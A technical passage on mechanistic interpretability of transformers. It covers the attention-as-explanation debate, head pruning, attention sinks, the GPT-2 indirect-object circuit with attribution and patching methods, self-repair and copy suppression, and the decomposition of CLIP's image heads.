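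Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention by forcing the weights to be equal and retraining. On news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. We can learn little about attention by changing the weights of a model that hardly needs it. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. It already varied a great deal for notes of patients without diabetes, which made the alternative weights for those notes less surprising.

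To find a realistic alternative, they trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. It did so, although its weights differed less from the original's than those found for individual texts. On film reviews, a second model with clearly different weights scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

In another test, they gave the attention weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. If the weights mark important words, they should help this network too:

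| Weights given to the simple network | F1 on diabetes notes | F1 on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most, and on film reviews the adversary's weights helped less than equal weights. On a second set of medical notes, about anemia, the adversary's weights did as well as the original weights, but they had also stayed closer to the originals there.

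Both sides agreed that very different attention weights can produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should worry anyone looking for the only true account of how a model reached its answer. They maintained that attention can still provide an explanation, if not the only one, and that learned weights contain information about which words matter. Their evidence supports the claim about learned weights, but a word can be informative in general without having caused a particular prediction.

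Later results depended on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the trained adversary failed to produce different weights for question answering and sentence inference. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words until the prediction flipped, and found that weights multiplied by their gradients ranked words better than weights alone. Researchers still use attention to explain predictions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that scores the sentences of a legal case, and tests the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences to see whether the prediction changes.

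### Heads that act alone and heads that compose

A transformer has many heads in many layers, so these experiments don't settle what one head's pattern means. But in transformers too, a vector can contain information about words other than the one at its position. After the first attention layer, for example, the vector at the position of "was" may hold information about "waste".

Elhage and colleagues connect their path expansion to the dispute. A head's attention pattern is informative if the head acts alone, as in a one-layer model. Jain and Wallace's simpler network resembles this case because each of its vectors depended on one word. Its attention agreed much better with the other measures.

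A head's attention pattern can be misleading when heads compose, as they do in induction. The induction head's pattern explains many predictions well, but the previous-token head's pattern does not show its role in them.

A head can put much of its attention on the first token with little effect on its output, so attention weights can mislead even when a head acts alone. Few heads in a deep model do act alone, because most read a residual stream to which many earlier layers have already added.

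### Pruning heads from trained models

Removing a head is a more direct way to test whether it matters. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) did this with an English-to-French translation model. They removed one head at a time from the encoder, the part of the model that processes the English sentence, without retraining the model. Only eight of the 96 removals significantly changed translation quality, and four of those improved it.

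The other 88 heads weren't necessarily useless, because one head can make up for the loss of another. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from across the whole model at once, starting with those that seemed least important, they could take out about 20% before quality noticeably suffered. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the figure was about 40%. Performance fell sharply beyond that. Most individual layers still worked with one head, but leaving only one head in the last layer that connects the decoder to the encoder lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 13.56 points from the full model's score of about 36.

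In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues removed far more heads. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. In an English–Russian model, closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. The encoder could adapt while the gates closed, so the remaining heads may have taken over functions from the others. The remaining heads often had recognisable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object.

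Voita and colleagues also compared each head's importance with its "confidence", the average size of its largest attention weight. They excluded weight on the end-of-sentence token, so attending to that token did not raise a head's confidence. Confident heads tended to be the important ones. The main exception was a first-layer head that attended to the rarest words in a sentence. It was the most important head in its layer but had low confidence.

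Neither pruning study tested whether the heads it could remove were mostly inactive. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) treats their results as evidence of redundancy, and adds that newer causal work finds a head's effect can depend on the context. For example, removing BERT's verb-finding head should do little damage in a text where it would mostly attend to the separator.

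### Attention sinks in language models

In 2023, Xiao and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" for the tendency of language models to put large weights on the first token regardless of its content. They used this tendency to process very long texts with less memory. A model can discard the keys and values of many old tokens if it keeps those of the first few. In Llama 2 7B, they saw mostly local attention in the first two layers and heavy attention to the initial tokens in the layers above.

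*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracks how sinks develop in three open models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu ran saved versions of each model on random tokens containing a repeated pair, and counted a head as a first-token head if it gave the first token at least 30 times as much attention as a baseline position. By the end of training, 58% of heads in Pythia 1B, 81% in OLMo 1B and 76% in OLMoE met this threshold.

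These heads appeared gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. In OLMo, their share jumped from 7% to 70% between consecutive measurements at 117 and 264 billion training tokens. OLMo and OLMoE had formed induction heads much earlier, after about 20 billion tokens, so sinks are unlikely to be a by-product of the sudden change during which induction heads form, at least in these two models. Xu had only one training run of each model, and the gaps between measurements were large.

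The first two layers contained no first-token heads at any stage in any of the three models. Xu attributes this to the architecture and suspects that attending to the first token by default becomes useful only after earlier layers have mixed information between positions. But the architecture can't entirely rule out such heads in these layers, because second-layer induction heads in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to the start token by default.

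Some induction heads became first-token heads later in training, so Xu could test what they still contributed. Removing three such heads from Pythia when they had just formed lowered accuracy on the repeated pairs by 10.2 percentage points. Removing them at the end of training, when they attended to the first token, made no meaningful difference. In OLMoE, removing a former induction head that had become a first-token head also had almost no effect. Another former induction head had started to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

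So when two heads stop looking like induction heads, one may still contribute to induction while the other has stopped. The test covered only this task, so the first-token heads may still do something else on ordinary text. The final models predicted the repeated pairs correctly only about 4% to 5% of the time, so Xu had to compare each result with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers.

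### Why models keep sinks, and how to avoid them

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks also help deep models keep the vectors at different positions distinct. Heads blend information from the positions they read into the destination, which over many layers could make these vectors too similar. A head that attends mostly to the first token adds little to this blending.

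If softmax forces heads to find a resting place, a different formula should make sinks less necessary. One option, known as softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

A_ij = e^{s_ij} / (1 + Σ_k e^{s_ik}),

where s_ij is the attention score. This has the same effect as an extra token that always scores 0 and has an empty value. With three sources that all score −3, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 1/3, while softmax-1 gives them only 0.13 in total.

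*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) compares ordinary softmax with softmax-1 in a simplified model where only one token matters. With ordinary softmax, heads that did not focus on this token had to attend to irrelevant ones. Softmax-1 reduced this unwanted attention, and the heads became more specialised.

Another option is to keep softmax and add a gate. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that gating the output of attention improved language models and largely removed their attention sinks. In its simplest form, the gate is one number g_i between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the stream at the destination:

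h(x)_i = g_i Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j.

When a head has no useful information to move, its gate can close, so the head doesn't need to attend to a token with a small value vector. Unlike the gates that Voita and colleagues used for pruning, this gate can open for one token and close for the next. The head's attention weights still add up to one even when the gate is almost closed. If the head puts a weight of 0.9 on "Paris" but its gate is 0.01, it multiplies the vector from "Paris" by 0.009 before writing it to the residual stream.

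## The indirect-object circuit: separating each head's contribution

Attention weights and vector lengths don't show how a head affects the prediction, so researchers also compare each head's output with the prediction. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The circuit they found has become a standard test case for new methods, including the projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues.

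When GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the last clause and John is its subject, so the task is called indirect object identification. One way to solve it is to list the names in the sentence, discard any that appears twice and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

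### Direct logit attribution

At the last position, the residual stream is a sum of 157 vectors, if we leave out constant bias terms: the embedding, the outputs of 144 heads and the outputs of 12 MLP layers. The unembedding has one row for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised stream. Let u be the row for "Mary" minus the row for "John". Apart from normalisation, the logit difference is then

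logit(Mary) − logit(John) = u · embedding + Σ u · head + Σ u · MLP,

where the sums run over all heads and all MLP layers. Each component gets a score, and the scores add up to the logit difference. This method is direct logit attribution.

In a made-up example with three heads, the stream has four entries, u = (1, −1, 0, 0), and normalisation divides the stream by 2.

| Component | Vector it adds | Dot product with u | Score after dividing by 2 |
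|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | (2, −2, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Head B | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Head C | (−1.5, 1.5, 0, 0) | −3 | −1.5 |
| MLP layers | (0.5, −0.5, 1, −1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | (2, −2, 2, −2) | 4 | 2 |

Heads A and B favour "Mary", and head C favours "John". A head that raised both names' logits equally would score zero, which is one reason to attribute the difference between two logits rather than a single logit. The method also requires logits rather than probabilities. *TPA* (2025), which traces next-token probabilities back to parts of a model, points out that softmax is not linear, so the probability changes from separate heads do not add up to the whole layer's change.

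### Holding the normalisation fixed

Before the unembedding, GPT-2 normalises the stream at each position:

LN(x) = γ (x − mean(x)) / σ(x) + β.

Here mean(x) is the average of the stream's entries and σ(x) is their standard deviation. The learned vectors γ and β rescale and shift each entry.

Most of the final layer normalization doesn't prevent us from separating the components' contributions. Subtracting the mean is linear, so we can subtract each component's own mean and get the same total. The scale γ multiplies each entry by a fixed number, so we can build it into the unembedding. The shift β adds a constant to the logit difference between two given names, whatever the rest of the text.

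The exception is σ, which depends on the whole stream. Researchers usually record its value on a normal run and treat it as a constant, so that every component's dot product is divided by the same number. In the table, σ, the standard deviation of the final stream's entries, is 2.

With σ at its recorded value, the scores break down the logit difference exactly, but they only approximate the effect of removing a head's output. Without head B, the stream in our example would be (1, −1, 2, −2), with a standard deviation of 1.58. The logit difference would be 2/1.58, or 1.26. It would fall by 0.74, which is less than head B's score of 1, because the smaller divisor enlarges the remaining contributions.

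In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error by removing the varying divisor, σ, from GPT-2 models. They replaced σ with a fixed average in one normalisation step at a time and briefly trained the model after each replacement. The final loss of GPT-2 small was 0.067 higher than that of a model with the same extra training and standard normalisation. For GPT-2 XL, which is about twelve times as large, the gap was 0.025.

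They then removed each head's output from the final stream and compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct attribution. The two differed by 49% of the average effect in the original GPT-2 small but agreed exactly in the model without normalisation.

The 49% error doesn't carry over directly to the logit difference between two names. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that a change in σ rescales the entire logit, not just the part that comes from the head. If removing a head shrinks σ by 2%, a logit of 15 gains about 0.3, which could exceed the contribution of a weak head, while a logit difference of 3.56 gains only about 0.07. The approximation should therefore work better for "Mary" minus "John" than for "Mary" alone.

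A few neurons in GPT-2 medium regulate the model's confidence through the divisor σ, which direct attribution treats as given. Fixing their activations at an average value raises the loss, but it made no difference in the version without normalisation. Baroni and colleagues found that this version was too confident in its predictions.

### Direct and indirect effects

Direct logit attribution also misses any head that acts through other heads, as a previous-token head does in induction.

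In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define three effects of replacing a component's output. The total effect is the change in the logits when all later components recompute their outputs in response. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its normal output, so the replacement can reach the logits only through the sum. The indirect effect is the change when the component itself keeps its normal output but later components take the values they would have had after the replacement. If σ is fixed and the replacement is a vector of zeros, the direct effect has the same size as the direct attribution.

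Activation patching measures a head's total effect. It requires a second prompt that lacks the information of interest, for example a sentence from the same template with three unrelated names. Researchers record the head's output on this second prompt, then run the original prompt with the recorded output in place of the head's own and let the later layers respond. If the logit difference falls, the head was carrying information that the second prompt lacks. They can also patch in the other direction, to see whether the head's output from the original prompt restores the right answer when inserted into a run on the second.

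Activation patching takes one run per component, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the results for all components at once. This method, called attribution patching, can give poor estimates. Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 indirect-object prompts and found that the estimates were no more accurate in a model without normalisation, so other non-linear steps must be causing most of the error.

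Activation patching cannot tell us which route an effect takes. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this purpose. It tests the connection between a sender head and a receiver, which can be the query, key or value input of other heads or the final residual stream:

1. Run the model on the original and the second prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from the second prompt and every other head its recorded output from the original prompt. Let MLP layers and normalisation steps recompute.
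3. Record what the receiver computes from its input in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the value from step 3 and let everything after it recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of a normal run, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route that passes through another head. Routes through MLP layers remain open, so "direct" has a slightly wider meaning here than in direct logit attribution.

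### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

Wang and colleagues began with the final stream as the receiver and worked backwards. Replacing the output of heads 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero), 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. At "to", these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they read, so the researchers called them name movers. To test for copying, they applied each head's W_OV and the unembedding to the stream at a name's position. That name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

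The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They used path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called these four the S-inhibition heads because the heads reduce attention to the subject. They then repeated the procedure on the inputs of the S-inhibition heads and found earlier heads that detect the repeated name.

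The table lists all 26 heads in the order in which they act on the example sentence.

| Class | Heads | Attends | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | from "went" to the first "John" | the identity of "John", which the induction heads' keys use |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first | that "John" is a repeat, and where it occurred before |
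| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | from the second "John" to "went" | the same information, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from "to" to the second "John" | a signal in the name movers' queries that steers them away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from "to" to "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | from "to" to "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
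| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | from "to" to one or more of the names | little, until the name movers are missing |

Some of these roles are approximate. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 also attend to other tokens, and the researchers called them fuzzy members of their classes.

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers apart from "John" in two ways, by passing on which name to avoid or by passing on which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that reversed or scrambled one kind of information and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from them into the original run. The resulting logit differences were close to

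2.31 s_pos + 0.99 s_tok.

Here s_pos is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and s_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 if the two names swap roles. Reversing the position alone changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The S-inhibition heads therefore rely mainly on a pointer to the first "John" and only secondarily on the name itself. Lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference, which suggests that the pointer encodes the distance between the two occurrences.

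The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get the pointer from other heads. The duplicate-token and induction heads supply it through value-composition. Altering the position information in their outputs had at least 88% of the effect of altering it in the S-inhibition heads. The induction heads therefore help to mark a repeated name here, rather than promoting the next token as they do in Elhage and colleagues' account.

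Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce the pointer, and their circuit leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing them all left the model unable to do the task.

### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues isolated the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average, then applied three tests to the result.

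The first is faithfulness, or how close the circuit comes to the full model's performance. The model's logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the model's.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything that the model uses. Removing the same heads from a complete circuit and from the full model should do similar damage. The damage was similar for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which the logit differences of the circuit and the model were up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes without any obvious pattern.

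A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary heads. For every head, the researchers found a set of other heads they could remove first and still see the logit difference change when they removed that head too. For some heads, this change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. A smaller circuit of 13 heads left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three fuzzy heads, yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, making it more faithful than the full circuit. Its gaps became apparent only when the researchers removed the name movers or other classes of heads, because the full model could compensate for the loss and the smaller circuit could not.

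The researchers also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause made the model assign the subject a higher probability than the indirect object 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The researchers concede that one could have made this prediction without knowing the circuit.

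### Backup heads and self-repair

Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, even though they do most of the copying. Heads that had contributed little now raised the logit for "Mary", and the two negative heads lowered it less. Four of the eight backup heads also resemble name movers in normal operation, while the others attend to both names or mainly to the subject.

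Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, had taught the model to cope with missing heads. But McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays. In one example, replacing layer 18's output made layer 20 promote the answer more strongly. When they replaced the output of a middle layer, later components together made up for about 70% of the lost logit, partly because other attention layers raised the answer's logit more and partly because late MLP layers stopped lowering it.

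Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair of individual heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in models from several families, mostly for heads in later layers. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

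Part of this repair happens without any backup. Removing a head whose output aligns with the rest of the stream lowers σ, which enlarges what remains, as in the example with head B. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough indication. Much of the remaining repair often came from a few MLP neurons, and these differed between prompts.

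They also tentatively suggest that backup heads exist because several heads can do the same task, and the first one to do it leaves a signal that it is done. Without that head, the signal would be missing, so the next head would do the task. In support, they note that backup name movers start moving names when given the stream that the name movers normally read. But previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, so the explanation may apply only to some heads.

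A small effect from removing a head, such as Michel and colleagues found for most heads in their translation model, is therefore weak evidence that the head is unimportant. This is less of a problem for finding circuits. The largest effects are many times larger than the rest, so an important head usually stands out even if the model compensates for much of the loss.

### Negative heads and copy suppression

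Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the right answer, which seems a strange thing for a model to learn. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains this using head 10.7's behavior on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In general, the head suppresses a token that the model is about to predict if that token has already appeared.

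The weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues computed an expanded OV table, using the output of the first MLP layer in place of the plain embedding. For 85% of the vocabulary, the token the head reads is among the ten tokens it suppresses most. They also built a QK table that compares predicted tokens on the query side with tokens in the text on the key side. For 96% of possible predictions, the best match was the predicted token itself.

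They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept only the head's output from the 5% of source tokens the model predicted most strongly there, and only the part of that output that lowered the source token's own logit. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

On the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", and "Mary" has already appeared, so head 10.7 suppresses the correct answer. The head reduces the model's loss across its training data, but a researcher who knew only this task would conclude that it makes the model's predictions worse.

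Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to it less and suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads. Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to it more and copy it. It is still unclear what they respond to, because removing the direction that represents "Mary" in the unembedding had little effect on most of them.

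### When later components erase a head's output

Direct logit attribution assumes that what a head writes stays in the residual stream until the end. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit and a later component responds by adding −0.7x. The early head gets a score of x, but removing it also removes the response, so the logit changes by only 0.3x. We could call the 0.7x difference self-repair, although no other head has taken over the early head's function.

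Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of this in a small model with four layers. They measured how much of a head's output b remained in the stream a with the ratio

(a · b) / ‖b‖²,

which is 1 if the stream contains exactly one copy of b and 0 if it contains none. For head 0.2, the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention heads of layer 2, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together erased about 90% of the output. When the researchers prevented these heads from reading head 0.2's output through their values, the ratio after the layer was still 0.91. The erasure is therefore a response to what head 0.2 wrote.

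The researchers then constructed four prompts on which direct attribution gives a false result. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and head 0.2 appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But the head's score hardly changed when the researchers gave it unrelated text. Head 0.2 writes much the same vector whatever its input, and later heads remove most of it. Other heads with high scores on the same prompts lost them when their inputs changed, so this test can identify misleading scores.

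The study covers one head in one small model, but newer work suggests that erasure is common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions in which layers write in seven families of open models. In five families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

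GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so direct logit attribution may be less reliable in many newer models than its results on the indirect-object task suggest.

### What an ablation puts in a head's place

The results of removing a head also depend on what replaces its output. Researchers use three main options:

| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output |
|---|---|
| Zero | a vector of zeros |
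| Mean | the head's average output over a set of prompts |
| Resample | the head's output on another prompt |

Suppose a head writes 6 at some position for one name and 4 for another, and later layers have adapted to values of about 5. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with 5, which removes only the information about the name. Zero ablation also removes the constant 5, so later layers receive an input unlike any in training. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps for this reason. Resampling inserts a value the head produces on another input, but a single sample may match the original, so researchers have to average over many.

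The choice of prompts also matters for mean ablation. In every indirect-object sentence, one name occurs twice, so an average over such sentences would still contain information about the repetition. Wang and colleagues removed this information by averaging over sentences with three different names instead. They averaged separately for each template to keep the grammar the same. Their 87% faithfulness figure depends on these choices.

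Rushing and Nanda compared all three options on a head in a small Pythia model, using the tokens where the head contributed most. Zero ablation reduced σ on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resampling on 90.66%. They also saw zero ablation of a head in the last attention layer raise the correct logit even where the head had been helping. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding σ fixed during the experiment.

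### Attribution from a single forward pass

Path patching needs a well-chosen second prompt and a separate experiment for every connection. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) proposes UNPACK, which traces connections from one ordinary run. Freezing the attention patterns made the one-layer model linear. UNPACK freezes them too, along with how strongly each MLP neuron fires and the divisor σ in every normalisation step.

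The method starts with the direct logit attribution of each component and passes it backwards as credit. It first divides a head's credit among the source positions, according to how much each one added to the head's output in the relevant direction. It then gives a third of the credit to the components that wrote the head's queries, a third to those that wrote its keys and a third to those that wrote its values. It repeats these steps until all the credit reaches the embeddings. The researchers chose the equal split, but the results changed little under the other settings they tried.

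Chen and colleagues checked the method against the indirect-object circuit on 100 prompts. For each receiving head, they ranked the earlier heads that fed it, leaving out layer 0.

| Connection in the circuit | Median rank | How often UNPACK found it |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads' values | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to the S-inhibition heads' values | 2 | 96% |
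| Previous-token heads to the induction heads' keys | 3 | 98% |

The method also correctly linked the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries rather than their keys. Among the heads feeding the keys, the S-inhibition heads ranked only tenth and appeared in less than half of the runs.

Leaving out layer 0 makes these results look better. It excludes two of the three duplicate-token heads, so the duplicate-token row includes only head 3.0. It also excludes components that get a lot of credit on every prompt, with or without a repeated name. These components seem to add something close to a constant, like head 0.2 in the four-layer model.

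To detect these components, the researchers had to compare the results with those from sentences containing three different names. Without a repeated name, the circuit's heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the important inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often. The drop for its heads in layers 7 and 8 was only about 15 points, no larger than for some heads outside the circuit. So UNPACK can suggest connections from one prompt, but researchers need a second to tell which ones belong to the task.

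### The same heads as weight components

These methods all treat a head as the smallest unit. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) divides heads further, splitting each of the 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 small's attention and MLP layers into 6,144 components. Each component reads one direction, writes another, and is active only on some tokens. The training procedure links each component to a feature of the model's activations and uses no information about the circuit.

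The components fit the heads' known roles. In induction head 5.5, one query component is active on names and one key component is active on tokens that follow names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern. An output component of head 5.5 and one from duplicate-token head 3.0 were among the strongest inputs to the value components of S-inhibition head 8.6. Removing one query-key pair from head 8.6 greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name.

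This ties parts of the circuit to specific weights, but it does not yet explain how head 5.5 picks the right token. In the example sentence, "and" and "went" both follow names, so a component for "token after a name" cannot by itself pick out the token after "John". Cao and colleagues say they did not find a component specific enough to do this and only partly understand several similar components.

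## CLIP's image heads: contributions split by head and by image patch

Direct logit attribution gives each head one score. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over source positions, we can split that score by source. In a vision transformer, the sources are image patches, so anyone can check the result by looking at the picture. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) split CLIP's head contributions this way in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*.

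CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to produce similar vectors for a photograph and its caption. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's vector with those of sentences such as "An image of a Chihuahua" and picking the closest.

### One term per layer, head and patch

The image encoder cuts the image into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector, as a language model does with tokens. It also adds a class token, an extra position that doesn't correspond to any patch. There is no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. After the last layer, a matrix P projects the class token's residual stream into the space that images and texts share.

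Only the class token reaches the output, so we need only the heads' outputs at that one destination. If z_i is the stream at position i just before layer l, and A_i is the weight that the class token gives to position i in head h of that layer, then

image vector = P z_class + Σ_l P MLP_l + Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i c_{i,l,h}, where c_{i,l,h} = A_i P W_OV z_i.

Here z_class is the class token's starting vector and MLP_l is what the MLP layer in block l adds to it. The model that Gandelsman and colleagues studied most closely, ViT-L, has 24 layers of 16 heads each and divides the image into 256 patches, which gives almost 99,000 attention terms. As in GPT-2, the divisor in the final normalisation must be held at its recorded value.

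Every term is a vector in the shared space, so its dot product with a sentence's vector measures how much it moves the image towards that sentence. Take a made-up model with two heads and an image with three patches, and compare each term with "An image of a heron":

| | Patch with the bird | Patch with water | Patch with sky | Total for the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 6 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
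| Head B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total for the patch | 7 | 3 | −1 | 9 |

Each row adds up to one head's contribution, and each column adds up to one patch's contribution. Most of head B's evidence for a heron comes from the water.

### Which layers write to the output

To find the terms that matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their averages over ImageNet's validation images. They did this only in the final sum, so later layers still received the original values. Averaging the terms of all MLP layers lowered ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12%. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points in a smaller model and by 1.7 points in a larger one.

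Averaging all attention layers except the last four also made little difference, while averaging those four as well reduced accuracy drastically. The 64 heads in these four layers of ViT-L therefore write most of what distinguishes one image from another. Earlier layers still matter because they shape the vectors that these heads read, but the sum does not show this indirect influence.

### Describing a head in words

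A language model's unembedding links a head's output to tokens, while CLIP's text encoder can link it to whole sentences. Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan to choose sentences for each head. It starts with 3,498 general image descriptions written by ChatGPT and records one head's output on many images. It computes the dot product of each description with each output and selects the description whose dot products vary most across the images. It then removes that description's direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats the search.

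These are some of the first descriptions it found for heads in ViT-L:

| Head | First descriptions | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 22.1 | a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval | shape |
| 22.11 | a charcoal gray color, a sepia-toned photograph | colour |
| 21.11 | photographs from Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro | location |
| 23.10 | six subjects, four people, the number 3 | counting |
| 22.8 | the letters V, F and D | letters |
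| 21.4 | dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies | unclear |

The roles are the researchers' own summaries, but searching for images with similar outputs from a single head supported several of them. The search returned other black-and-white objects when it used a colour head, and other pictures with two objects when it used a counting head.

With 60 descriptions per head, the researchers could replace each late head's output with its projection onto those descriptions, replace everything else with its average, and still get 72.77% accuracy. That accuracy alone is weak support for the descriptions. A value in this model has only 64 entries, so a head's output can vary in at most 64 independent directions, and 60 directions nearly fill that space whatever their labels. Better evidence is that, for every set size from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT descriptions preserved more accuracy than the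 same number of common English words or random vectors.

TextSpan also selects for variation across images, so it misses anything a head adds equally to every image. Not every head has a clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads may do nothing coherent, that the pool of candidate descriptions may lack the right ones, or that some heads make sense only in combination with others. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) scores how well a head's descriptions fit a single concept.

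### Removing the background

The descriptions can help to correct a model that relies on the wrong evidence. Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and CLIP often mistakes a land bird over water for a waterbird. Gandelsman and colleagues used the descriptions to pick out the heads concerned with location and replaced their direct contributions with averages. In ViT-L, accuracy changed as follows:

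| Bird and background | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird over water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Waterbird over land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird over water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Land bird over land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

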